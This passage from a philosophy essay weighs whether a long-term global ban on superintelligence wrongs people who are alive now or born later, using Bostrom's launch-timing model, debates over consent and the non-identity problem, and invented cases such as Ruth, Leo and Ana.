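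Bostrom's tables support this. Without discounting, never launching is best in only one of the cases he tabulates, where the risk begins at 99% and never falls. With a 3% discount rate and no progress on safety, never launching is best if the initial risk is 50% or more. That threshold rises to 80% if life after success is twice as good, or if the person choosing is also averse to risk in the way described above. If safety improves at all, even by a tenth of a per cent a year, the best policy is always to launch eventually.

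Some of the waits, however, are extremely long. With a 3% discount rate, safety improving by 0.1% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the best launch date is 142 years away. If the risk starts at 80%, it is 612 years away. For people alive today, such a pause is effectively permanent. In the model, about 3% of them are still alive after 142 years, but only because a 100-year-old has the same chance of dying each year as a 10-year-old.

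This simplification also makes short waits look more harmful than they are. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5% die each year. The actual rate is less than 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year among roughly 8.2 billion people. Most of the people who will die of old age are still decades from doing so. With a more realistic death rate, fewer people would die during the first decade of waiting, so the best launch date in the example above would be several years later.

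In the more elaborate versions of the model, researchers learn most about safety once they have a complete system to study. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until developers can launch superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before they do. A ban on development would do nearly the opposite, because it would stop the work before there was a complete system to study. Bostrom's proposal also assumes that developers could study the finished system without losing control of it, which supporters of a ban often doubt.

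### Old and young, rich and poor

Ruth and Leo can agree on every fact and still disagree about a ban. If ten years of research would make a launch much safer, and treatment would follow the launch at once, Leo can wait ten years and Ruth probably can't. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and are less likely to survive until a safer attempt.

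Many moral philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching superintelligence sooner, because it gives extra weight to the interests of the sick and the poor. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

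It is harder to say whether the old count as worse off than the young. Ruth has less time left, but she has already had eighty years. Bostrom doesn't think the years a person has already had should weaken her claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at thirty, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim merely because he has lived less, and if the length of a whole life is what matters, their claims are equal.

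If we compare whole lives, people in rich countries who are now about eighty may be the worst off. Recent trends suggest that today's children will live longer than they will because of decades of further medical progress, and people who are a hundred have already had longer lives. Bostrom takes this as another reason to develop superintelligence quickly.

But he ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence, and a prioritarian could instead look at how badly off people end up in each possible outcome. If a launch kills everyone, a five-year-old gets only five years of life, far less than Ruth has already had and less than nearly anyone would get under a ban. A prioritarian who gives special weight to the shortest lives therefore has a reason to fear a failed launch that doesn't depend on how long people live at present.

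What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view would change the result more. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. Leo is fifty years short of seventy and would very likely reach it under a ban. If years beyond seventy count for nothing and his quality of life stays the same, he would gain almost nothing from superintelligence and could lose fifty years. If superintelligence doubled his quality of life, a launch would be worth a risk of up to 50%. Ruth's cup is already full, so she would lose little from either a ban or extinction. The interests of the young therefore dominate, and Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would be significantly later.

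He nevertheless rejects the view. He thinks it is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of abilities, none of which a rejuvenated ninety-year-old would have. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged eighty and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds of them would part with no more than a month. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, even when they are ill. But it is not evidence that the nine-hundredth year of a healthy life would be worth as much as the thirtieth, which the figure of 97% relies on.

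### What Bostrom sets aside

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also sets aside which countries or companies would profit most, and what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status or whether we live in a simulation. He assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, though he warns that in practice a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or require an enforcement regime that drifts towards totalitarianism. He says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

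Haggstrom finds this disclaimer unsatisfactory. He sees the paper as largely an argument for rushing ahead, and accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics call the advice reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Haggstrom still holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study that perspective first and leaving the other for a future that a misaligned superintelligence might prevent.

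In the forum discussion below the paper, Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction about how people would quote it, and Bostrom replied that this was plausible. Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the perspective as correct, or as the one he would endorse after considering everything. He regards it as one possible part of a more complex view, like a party in a parliament of moral theories. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and it limits what supporters of a fast launch can take from the paper. They can use it to show that existing people may lose a great deal under a ban, but not to determine how to weigh that loss against anything else.

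Another participant in the discussion objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a small chance of immortality. The objection is only partly fair. With a 1% chance of success, 1,400 years are worth 14 in expectation, which is less than 40, so under the simplest model our ancestors should have declined. With a 4% chance, they are worth 56, so our ancestors should have accepted, and if they had, we would very probably not be here.

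### A lottery with the same expected lifespan

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of doom can be read more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Before the selection, each person could expect 42 more years of life (0.03 × 1,400), slightly more than the present 40. On the simplest model, this lottery is therefore better than a ban, just as a 97% risk of killing everyone is. But hardly anyone would think it right to kill almost eight billion people so that about 250 million could live for centuries.

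The gamble that Bostrom analyses looks worse than the lottery if we care at all about what happens afterwards. The lottery's survivors could have children and carry on whatever people value about human life, but a failed launch would leave no survivors.

A defender of the model can reply that it only identifies which option gives people more years of life on average. That option can still be unacceptable. Bostrom's later versions also lower the tolerable risk by including impatience and caution. This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% risk, but the comparison with a lottery applies to whatever threshold they produce. With a 3% discount rate, the simple model's threshold was 44%, and a lottery that killed 44% of humanity would also be an atrocity.

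It may be more promising to deny that the two cases are morally alike. Running the lottery means killing particular people for the benefit of others, whereas governments that reject a ban allow a technology to go ahead and hope that it kills nobody. The lottery would also leave an extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, while a failed launch would treat everyone the same. The first difference is real, but it defends the governments better than the developers, who would be launching a system they knew might kill everyone. The second offers little reassurance, since a failed launch would treat people equally only because it would kill them all.

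The comparison weakens the case against a ban less when the risk is small. A lottery that killed 3% of humanity would kill about as many people as now die in four years, and would still be terrible to carry out. But most of us accept some risk of death, such as the risk from surgery, for a longer or better life, as long as we have a say.

### Who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation, and Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. He doesn't require unanimous agreement because that would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he finds somewhat excessive.

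In the forum discussion, Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help her make it. One can work out how different choices would affect people's interests without settling who ought to choose. He added that the actual decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

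This is a fair description of the model's purpose, but the comparison with surgery fails when it comes to consent. A heart patient risks only her own life, whereas if Ruth accepts a 50% risk because she has little time left, Leo faces the same risk and cannot refuse it. Even a worldwide majority vote would not fully solve this, because those who voted against would face the danger too.

A supporter of superintelligence can answer that Ruth has not consented to the ban either, and that the ban may also lead to her death. That is true, and her government should take her grievance seriously. But if Leo blocks a launch, he stops other people from endangering him and Ruth dies of the illness she already had, whereas a failed launch would itself kill Leo. We do not usually think that a dying patient may demand a treatment that could kill her neighbours, however much she stands to gain. How strongly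 this supports a ban depends on the risk. Society permits driving and air travel, although they occasionally kill people who agreed to neither, and superintelligence might belong in the same category if the probability of disaster were low enough.

### What people want besides their own survival

Bostrom judges outcomes by how many years people live and how good those years are. Kulveit points out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. An outcome can frustrate these wishes even if it gives people more good years on average.

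Bostrom does consider people's wish for others to do well. Ruth may prefer a later, safer launch because she loves Leo, who could lose sixty years of life, while Leo may prefer an earlier one because he loves Ruth, who will die soon without it. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out across the whole population. In the forum discussion, he also addressed the wish to understand the world one lives in, suggesting that AI could help by explaining things better and that most people already find their devices and institutions opaque.

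Haggstrom points out that the cancelling works only among people who are alive now. He cares about later generations, but they don't yet exist to balance this by caring about him. He also doubts that most people's wishes resemble the model. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for a thousand-year life, she would reject even 1% and question your sanity. He offers no survey to support this, and a person who answered that way might not believe that anyone could deliver the thousand years. Still, he is right that overriding such a refusal for people's own good would be drastic paternalism.

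How much people care about humanity's survival is disputed. In the discussion beneath Bostrom's paper, one critic was confident that almost any politician would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive lived happily. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to how little people save or sacrifice for the distant future. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on managing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. This evidence suggests that most people care less about posterity than about themselves and their families, not that they don't care about it at all.

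Even moderate concern for humanity's survival can affect how much risk people should accept, and we can include it without counting the interests of anybody who doesn't yet exist. Suppose the average person values the survival of humanity after her death as much as 40 more years of her own life. A ban gives her 40 years of life and, if nothing else destroys humanity, satisfaction worth another 40 years from knowing that others will carry on. A successful launch gives her the same satisfaction and a longer life, while a failed one gives her neither. Including this concern lowers the highest risk of failure she should accept from 97% to 94% if success means 1,400 years of life, and from 33% to 20% if it means only 60. In the 1,400-year case, she would have to value humanity's survival as much as a thousand years of her own life for that limit to fall to 57%.

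In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". To a person who cares only about how long she lives, both statements describe the same kind of loss, and she should prefer whichever path gives her more time. Ruth, however, can see a difference. If nobody builds superintelligence, she will die within a few years, probably with Leo at her bedside, and she may reasonably prefer this to a gamble in which they might both live for centuries or both die tomorrow.

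## Do later generations wrong their own members by keeping the ban?

In 2180 Ana is thirty and the ban is 150 years old. It has lasted because people keep enforcing it. Inspectors visit data centres, legislatures fund the inspections, and police arrest anyone who trains a forbidden model. The founders of the ban did not make Ana worse off, because without it she would almost certainly never have existed. People who decide in 2180 to keep the ban cannot defend themselves this way, because Ana would go on existing if they all stopped enforcing it.

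### The argument from maintaining the ban

1. In 2180 Ana exists, and she will go on existing for now whether governments keep the ban or lift it.
2. Lifting it would give her some chance of cures and a much longer life, and some chance of an early death.
3. Suppose that, for her, the possible benefit outweighs the danger. Then keeping the ban leaves her with worse prospects than she would otherwise have had.
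4. Governments owe the people they govern a duty not to worsen their prospects in this way without a good enough justification.
5. So if governments have no such justification for keeping the ban, they breach a duty owed to Ana, and they wrong her.

None of these steps depends on how Ana came to exist. Her complaint is against the people who maintain the ban during her lifetime, so the argument can succeed even if the founders acted well. For example, an attempt at superintelligence in 2030 might have killed everyone, but by 2180 the danger might be small and governments might be keeping the ban out of habit.

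Ana can complain only about decisions made after her conception, in about 2149. The ban's adoption and any renewal in 2120 are part of the history that led to her existence. The decision in 2180 will also change who is born later, so a girl born in 2200 cannot complain about it, but she can complain if governments renew the ban in 2210. Under a permanent ban, then, everyone could have a complaint against the people in charge during their own lifetime.

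The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a similar argument about historical injustice. Many people whose ancestors were enslaved would never have been born without slavery, which makes it hard to say that slavery left them worse off. The philosopher George Sher focuses on later failures to repair the damage. In the encyclopedia's example, a girl named Eulah grows up in worse conditions because her government fails to protect civil rights or compensate for earlier harms. The government's failures after Eulah's conception can wrong her, even if she would not have existed without the original injustice.

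One objection to Sher's account is that it puts the blame on the wrong people, since descendants usually want to say that the original wrongdoers wronged them too. This objection is weaker against Ana's argument because she wants governments to use an option they have now. She isn't asking for compensation and needn't claim that anyone wronged her ancestors. But if she also feels that the people of 2030 wronged her, her argument doesn't support that.

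### What lifting the ban would be worth to her

Developers would need time to build superintelligence after the ban was lifted, especially if few people still knew how after 150 years. Suppose they need forty years and are ready to launch in 2220, when Ana is seventy. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance of success, in which case she lives to 300 instead of 85, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone that year. Assume that otherwise the work has no effect in her lifetime. Lifting the ban then gives her an expected gain of 86 years (0.4 × 215) and an expected loss of 1.5 years (0.1 × 15).

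If we swap the two probabilities, so that catastrophe is four times as likely as success, Ana still gains 21.5 years in expectation and loses only 6. The loss is small because by 2220 she has little of her ordinary life left. Lifting the ban can therefore be good for Ana even if it would be reckless, so whether governments should lift it depends on more than her interests.

The children who would die at ten in such a catastrophe would have little basis for a comparative complaint about the decision to lift the ban in 2180. Most of them would owe their existence to that decision, so if their short lives were worth living, it would not have made them worse off. They could complain about the people who launched superintelligence in 2220, because they already existed by then. The argument about maintaining the ban therefore has a counterpart for a launch. Whoever makes the final decision has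 to answer to everyone alive at the time, including people whom the earlier decision could not have harmed in this comparative sense.

### Duties to people who already exist

Philosophers have used the overlap between generations to avoid the non-identity problem in other cases. In *On Future Generations' Future Rights* (2008), Axel Gosseries asks whether members of future generations should have moral or legal rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, future people will have rights when they exist, based on the interests they have then. On this view, Ana's rights in 2180 can constrain a government that still has time to act on them, even if those rights didn't exist in 2030.

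Gheaus and Meijers (2025), in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap*, find arguments from overlap more promising than Gosseries does. They think such arguments can justify more of our beliefs about justice between generations, and that they reduce the need to appeal to impersonal considerations. A person-affecting critic of the ban would welcome this, because she could object to the ban in every generation on behalf of the people then alive.

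Overlap might also give the founders a duty that would benefit people in 2150 if fulfilled, even if the founders owe those people nothing directly. In *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem*, Brian Carey (2022) argues that fulfilling duties to children who are already alive would benefit distant generations. He says a child has a good chance of a fully flourishing life if, by trying and not giving up, she would tend to realise as many as possible of the projects most valuable for her. His argument starts from people's strong interest in being able to choose to raise such a child, even if they never make that choice. Carey calls this ability Capacity X, and argues that depriving someone of it makes her own life less than fully flourishing.

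He then imagines a policy that raises living standards for many generations. Eventually, however, the members of Generation Y can only raise children whose lives are worth living but who have no good chance of flourishing fully. Generation Y therefore lacks Capacity X, so its own members do not flourish fully either. Their parents in Generation X could not raise fully flourishing children, so they also lacked Capacity X. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the children who were alive when the adults chose the policy. Those children would have existed under any policy, so the adults have harmed them in the ordinary comparative sense.

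Leo, who is twenty when the ban begins, is one of the existing people to whom the founders could owe such a duty. If the ban denies Ana a fully flourishing life, Carey's reasoning might imply that it harms Leo. But eighty-five good years without superintelligence may be enough for full flourishing, in which case the argument doesn't apply. If they aren't enough, the founders are withholding Capacity X from Leo, but nobody has ever had it. Carey thinks our sense of wronging future people is strongest when a policy raises existing people far above any plausible minimum or pushes future people below it, and a ban need not do either.

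The risk of extinction is a further difficulty. Carey accepts that a policy that takes away Capacity X may be justified if it is needed to secure important goods such as food or healthcare. Survival is at least as important as those. A failed launch would also leave Leo unable to raise children at all, so concern for Capacity X could equally support the ban.

Carey offers his argument as a way to act before philosophers agree on what we owe to future people. He illustrates this with Albert, who has promised Charlie not to steal from Betty. The promise is a weaker reason not to steal than Betty's right to her property, but Albert can safely act on it because he knows that theft is wrong, even if he can't fully explain why. Unlike Albert, people who disagree about a ban don't know whether the stronger reasons favour keeping it or lifting it, so they cannot assume that a weaker reason supports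 the same choice.

Replying to critics in *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy’s Performativity*, Gosseries (2023) objects more generally to deriving benefits for one group from duties to another. He imagines a society with two racial groups, where we justify what we do for one entirely by what we owe the other. Even if everyone were treated rightly, this justification would leave out what we owe the first group. It might also get the amount of the benefits wrong, since how much we should leave future people may depend on how many of them will need it. He prefers a theory of fair distribution that applies directly to everyone and makes harm less central.

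This criticism damages Carey's argument more than it does the argument from maintaining the ban. When Ana objects in 2180, she relies on a duty owed to her, not to Leo or her parents. But in 2180 the argument still gives no direct claim to people not yet conceived, however many there will be.

### When the founders make the ban hard to lift

Suppose the founders want the ban to last even if later generations change their minds. In 2030 they destroy the most advanced chips, dismantle the factories that make them and delete the research. By 2180 the government would like to give Ana her chance, but it would need sixty years to recover the lost knowledge, and she will be dead by then.

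Ana cannot say that the founders made her worse off by destroying it, because the act that blocks her cure also helped cause her to exist. The government of 2180 can instead argue that it cannot have a duty to do the impossible. *Zipper arguments and duties regarding future generations* (2024) discusses the same principle, that "ought" implies "can", as a challenge to arguments that we have duties of justice regarding future generations whether or not we owe duties to them.

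So on the comparative account, neither the founders nor Ana's own government has wronged her by denying her the cure. This result is uncomfortable because Ana may have no complaint against anyone if the founders destroy everything, even though their successors would be open to complaints if the founders left the ban easy to lift.

The founders and later governments still bear part of the responsibility. The founders can harm people of their own time by making the ban irreversible. If forty years of research would have made a launch safe, Leo could have benefited at sixty, and the founders took that chance from him by destroying the research. The government of 2180 can begin rebuilding. The work may finish too late for Ana, but a child who is ten that year would be seventy when it is done, and that child has a complaint if the government refuses to start.

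The founders still seem to owe Ana some explanation. Suppose that instead of deleting the research in 2030, they seal it in an archive and secretly install a device that will erase it in 2180, and that, as in Parfit's case of the nuclear technician, the same people will be born whether or not they install it. Then the founders can harm Ana, because she would have existed anyway and might have had the cure. Yet deleting the research in 2030 seems about as objectionable as setting it to be erased in 2180. Anyone who agrees needs an objection to the immediate deletion that doesn't depend on its making Ana worse off.

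The founders of a ban can have good reasons to make it hard to lift, since a ban that one government could quickly end would not protect people for long. But they could require broad international agreement to lift it, or store the research under seal in several countries, without making the research permanently unusable. The safer they expect superintelligence to become, the harder it is to defend destroying what later people would need to build it.

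### Failing to help and stopping others from helping

A ban stops other people from building superintelligence, so a government that keeps one needs a better answer to Ana than that it never promised her a cure. That answer would be good if the government merely declined to build superintelligence itself, since nobody is obliged to take on every project that might benefit her, particularly such a dangerous one.

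The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition of harm on which an agent harms someone only if the agent causes or allows her to be worse off than she would have been had the agent not interacted with her at all. By this test, a government that does not pursue superintelligence does not harm Ana if nobody else in 2180 would attempt it. But if a laboratory is ready to try and the government closes it, Ana might have been better off without the government's interference. The comparison has to remove only this interference, because a government that had never dealt with Ana at all would not have provided her school or hospital either.

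Most of us think it is worse to stop a rescue than to decline to attempt one. Philippa Foot pointed out in a 1967 essay on double effect that we can "allow" a harm by standing aside while it happens or by removing an obstacle to it. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) describes someone who jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. McMahan says that an enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, while the firefighter, if he moves his own net to catch two other people, lets the jumper die. Matthew Hanser's *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) treats preventing a rescue as a category of its own.

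A state that closes its own superintelligence project is in some ways like the firefighter, because it withdraws help it was trying to provide. Police who raid someone else's laboratory are more like the enemy. But the person who jumped already had a net below, whereas the laboratory is still trying to make one for Ana. It may never succeed, and it could make something that kills her. Her complaint against the police is therefore weaker than the jumper's, though stronger than her complaint against a state that never tried to help.

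States that join a worldwide ban usually give up their own attempts to build superintelligence and also stop others from trying. To justify the enforcement, they need to explain why other people should not be allowed to try, and it is not enough to say that nobody has to provide Ana with a cure.

### Does protecting others justify the prevention?

The natural explanation is that the attempt endangers everyone else. Suppose an ambulance can reach a dying patient only by crossing a weak bridge, and people are asleep underneath. If the bridge is likely to collapse, police who close it don't wrong the patient, even though they prevent her rescue. She may have a claim that others not interfere with her rescue, but that claim doesn't cover a rescue that endangers so many others.

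If the chance of collapse is one in ten million, however, the police should probably let the ambulance cross. The size of the risk matters in the same way for a ban. If 10 billion people are alive in 2180 and live 85 years on average, about 118 million will die each year. A 0.1% risk of killing everyone means 10 million expected deaths, or about a month of ordinary deaths. A 20% risk means 2 billion, or about seventeen years of ordinary deaths. If superintelligence would prevent most ordinary deaths, governments would find a ban much harder to justify at a 0.1% risk than at 20%. Even at 0.1%, a defender of the ban can argue that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

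The bridge case leaves out that the people underneath are patients too. Almost everyone a ban protects from superintelligence will eventually die of something that superintelligence might have cured, and some of them would accept the danger. Their willingness weakens the case for prevention but doesn't remove it, because others, like Leo, would face the danger without having accepted it.

Governments maintaining the ban should also keep checking whether its reasons still hold. Evidence that superintelligence was too dangerous in 2030 may be a poor guide to whether it is too dangerous in 2180, particularly if people have spent the time studying how to make it safe. Regular review conferences, like those in MIRI's draft agreement, are of little use if the ban forbids the research delegates need to judge whether the danger has changed. Ana may have no right to a launch, but she has a stronger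 claim that governments should not keep her from a possible cure while refusing to find out whether the ban is still needed.

### Why each generation might wait

Even governments that review the ban honestly may keep postponing a launch, as Bostrom fears. The people who postpone it each time may be diligent and thinking clearly.

Suppose a vote is held every twenty years on whether to launch superintelligence or wait until the next vote, and people aged twenty-five have the deciding votes. By 2180 safety research has reduced the risk that a launch causes extinction to 20%, and every further twenty years of research cuts that risk by a fifth. A successful launch gives everyone then alive a very long life. People aged twenty-five have a 2% chance of dying before the next vote. Launching at once would give each of them an 80% chance of a very long life. Launching at the next vote, when the risk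 will be 16%, would give them a chance of about 82% (0.98 × 0.84), so they wait.

In 2200 a new group of twenty-five-year-olds faces a risk of 16%. Waiting raises their chance from 84% to about 85%, so they wait too. The groups of 2220 and 2240 do the same. By 2260 the risk is about 8% and another delay would reduce the voters' chance, so they choose to launch. Each earlier group waited to improve its own chance, and together they added eighty years to the ban.

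Better medicine would make the delay longer. If it cut the chance of dying between twenty-five and forty-five from 2% to 0.2%, the voters would lose almost nothing by waiting, and the launch would not come for 280 years. The delay would never end if the voters ignored even that small chance of dying and research kept reducing the risk of launching, however slightly. If research stopped making progress, waiting longer would gain them nothing, and they would have to either accept the remaining risk or give up on launching.

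The voters' reasoning leaves out old people. If the population is spread evenly between birth and eighty-five, and everyone dies at eighty-five, about 24% of the people alive at one vote will be dead by the next. Waiting improves a twenty-five-year-old voter's chance of a very long life if the risk is above about 9%, but it improves the chance for a person chosen at random from the whole population only if the risk is above about 61%. The answer can therefore depend heavily on who decides, although this measure is crude because it treats a death at five as no worse than a death at eighty-four and ignores everyone not yet conceived.

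The old could fairly complain that the young count their own small chance of dying and ignore the near certainty that others will. The young could reply that the old benefited from earlier postponements, which spared them a higher risk when they were young. This reply works better against someone who supported those postponements than against someone who always opposed them.

Ana could be on both sides of the dispute during her life. At thirty, she might be glad when the voters of 2180 decide to wait, since she is healthy and a 20% risk is frightening. At the vote of 2220, she is seventy, the risk is just under 13%, and she is unlikely to live until the next vote. She asks the voters to launch, and they tell her that launching will be safer in twenty years.

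## Can people be wronged by a ban that does not make them worse off?

Whatever complaints Ana has against the governments of her own lifetime, the founders can reply that she would almost certainly never have existed without the ban, so they have not made her worse off. That reply succeeds only if making someone worse off is the only way to wrong them, which many philosophers deny. Some think the founders could have violated her rights, or harmed her in a sense that doesn't depend on comparing her life with another she might have had. Others ask whether the founders could justify the ban to her, or whether they gave people like her any thought.

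Philosophers developed most of these accounts for cases in which someone inflicts something on future people, such as radiation or slavery. The ban inflicts nothing of that kind on Ana, who lives an ordinary human life of eighty-five years and dies of a disease that superintelligence might have cured. Even an account that solves the non-identity problem may not show that the ban wrongs her.

### A right to a cure

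In an example James Woodward used in 1986, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent has saved Smith's life but has still wronged him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Woodward's explanation that racial discrimination is unfair and stigmatises people, however it affects their other interests. If he is right, a person can have a complaint about an act that left her better off.

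Ana still has to name a right that the founders violated. An ordinary ban doesn't single anyone out as the agent singled out Smith. But suppose the founders let hospitals keep using the best medical AI and permanently barred one ethnic minority and its descendants from receiving that care. A member of that minority born in 2150 could make the same complaint as Smith, even if she would never have existed under a fairer law. Ana's complaint is different because nobody gets the cure under her ban.

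Woodward also thinks future people have a right that others not knowingly pursue policies that will kill, injure or poison them. He limits this right to cases where the policy has no weighty justification and a policy without such risks is available, as Harman (2004) notes in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*. Harman thinks these limits make the right needlessly complex, and that Woodward's account of which rights people have is ad hoc. Woodward denies that anyone has a right against an amputation that saves her life, and Harman doesn't see why people would then have a right against nuclear waste if they could not have existed without it. Even without the limits, the right would not help Ana, because the ban does not kill, injure or poison her. With them, the founders can also say that preventing extinction is a weighty justification and that building superintelligence is risky.

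She therefore needs a right to receive something. A right to a cure requires somebody who has a duty to provide it and is able to, and in 2030 there is no cure. The founders can only let developers try to build a machine that might find one, and a duty to allow this would be a duty to let developers endanger Leo and everyone else alive. Leo presumably has some right against that. Ingmar Persson raises a similar difficulty about procreation. If a child has a right not to be born with a serious impairment, and her parents have a right to have children in the way that suits them, nobody can respect both. When two supposed rights conflict so directly, one of them may not be a right, and a right to a cure that nobody has found looks like the weaker claim.

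Parfit considers another reply, that it can be wrong to cause someone to exist if we know she will have a right that nobody can fulfil. But this implies that too many people have acted wrongly. An enslaved couple who cannot escape might have a child who is sure to be a slave. The child has a right not to be a slave, but it seems harsh to say that the parents acted wrongly. Parents throughout history have also had children who would die of diseases that nobody could cure. If the founders wronged Ana by helping to bring her into a world without the cure, her own parents apparently did too.

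Ana can fairly answer that the founders, unlike her parents, could have decided against the ban. But her objection is then that the founders kept the cure from being found, and they did not owe anyone in 2030 a cure either.

### Can she waive the right?

Parfit has a further objection to appealing to rights, based on a letter to *The Times*. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born wrote in to complain. He conceded that he and his mother had struggled while he was young, but he was happy to be alive and angry at the implication that things would have been better without him. Parfit thinks the politician's remark did imply that the mother should ideally have waited, and he accepts that implication. But he doubts that the mother's violating her son's right to a good start in life can explain it, because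 the son could reply that he waives the right. Parfit compares him to someone who has a right to privacy and proposes marriage. The person who accepts does not violate that right. If Ana is glad to be alive, perhaps she waives her right to a cure in the same way.

David Velleman disagrees. He regards life as a predicament for which parents must equip their children, and he thinks a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances. Her being glad to have been born doesn't show that she has given up this right. And unlike the man who proposes marriage, Ana could not have given permission beforehand.

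Harman supports the same conclusion with the case of a man who survives a Nazi concentration camp. The experience deepens his understanding of life so much that his life as a whole is better than it would otherwise have been, and he doesn't wish that the Nazis had left him alone. They still wronged him terribly, and he can say so without contradicting himself. So a person can be glad of an act's consequences and still have a complaint about the act.

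Parfit allows that some people would not waive their rights, so rights may provide some objection to a policy that leaves later generations with fewer opportunities than other generations have. He doesn't extend this to Lesser Depletion, where later people live much better than those who made the choice, and the ban resembles that case more closely. The main problem for Ana's appeal to rights is therefore that it is hard to find a right the founders violated, rather than her gladness.

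### The gold bar

Seana Shiffrin imagines that someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift to you, and it hits you on the head. The gold more than makes up for the injury, but the person has still harmed you. Shiffrin uses cases like this to defend a non-comparative account, on which some conditions are harms in themselves. According to *Harming and Procreating* (Hanser 2009), her list includes broken limbs, disabilities, pain and death. All of them involve a serious conflict between a person's will and her experience, her life or her circumstances. On this account, Ana's last illness is a harm, and so is her death if she wants to go on living.

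Shiffrin also distinguishes preventative benefits, which spare someone a harm, from pure benefits, which give her something good. A doctor may break an unconscious man's arm if this is the only way to save his life, but nobody may break it without his consent just to help him win the lottery. Existence is a pure benefit, because a person who never exists does not suffer from it. So if the ban harms Ana, the founders cannot excuse themselves by saying that it gave her life. Hanser argues that only intended benefits can justify a harm, though he concedes that many people would reject this. His view leads to a similar conclusion, because the founders did not adopt the ban so that Ana could live.

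Under Shiffrin's distinction, a cure would have prevented a harm to Ana, whereas great wealth would have been a pure benefit. If we have stronger reasons to prevent harms than to provide pure benefits, she has more cause to complain about the disease than about the missing wealth.

On Harman's clearer standard, an action harms someone if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if she would not have existed without it. Harman counts these states as bad because they are worse than the normal healthy state of the species, which includes a normal human lifespan. By this standard, Ana's disease is bad for her, but dying at eighty-five is not early death, and ordinary ageing hardly counts as damage. The 215 further years that Ben would have lived are irrelevant. The woman who dies at sixty has a better case than Ana, and a child who dies of leukaemia at six has a better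 one still.

To decide whether a harmful act is wrong, Harman weighs the reasons on each side. Suppose the founders know that superintelligence would be safe. Under the ban, Ana and her contemporaries have good lives but suffer from many diseases. If there were no ban, Ben and his contemporaries would exist instead and have good lives free of those diseases. The benefits of existing are roughly similar for both groups, so they cancel out, leaving the diseases as a reason against the ban. Harman partly excuses ordinary parents because any child they could have would suffer similar harms. The founders would not have that excuse, because they could have allowed a future without these diseases.

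The risk of extinction strengthens the case for a ban. Harman imagines people who know that their descendants several generations later will suffer serious radiation injuries, and who can prevent this only by having no children and letting humanity die out. She thinks it is permissible for them to have children, because extinction would be a grave enough loss even counting only what it would mean to them and to the last generation. Founders who ban superintelligence because they fear it would kill everyone have at least as good a justification. Harman does not say how probable extinction must be, and at one in a billion the justification would be weak.

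In the later paper *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman holds that benefits cannot justify a harm if not acting would have given someone similar benefits. She argues that acting can still be wrong when we don't know whether it will lead to more people or fewer. The founders don't know this either, but much of their uncertainty is about whether anyone would be alive in 2150 without the ban. If nobody would be, there would be no similar benefits to prevent the ban's benefits from justifying its harms.

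Critics doubt that a person can count as harmed if her life is as good as it could have been. Gardner (2014) agrees that the non-comparative account is inadequate but argues that its failure does not rule out every harm-based solution. In Ana's case, a more pressing problem is that both Shiffrin and Harman require the agent to cause the bad state, and the founders did not make her ill.

### Does the ban explain why she has no cure?

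Hanser argues that causing someone to be in a bad state is not enough to harm them. Suppose a doctor operates on a very short-sighted patient and improves her vision from 20/250 to 20/200. Her vision is still poor, and in one sense he caused this state, since she would not have 20/200 vision if he had not operated. But he has only helped her. Hanser concludes that an agent harms someone if acting in that way rather than another helps explain why she is in a bad state rather than a better one.

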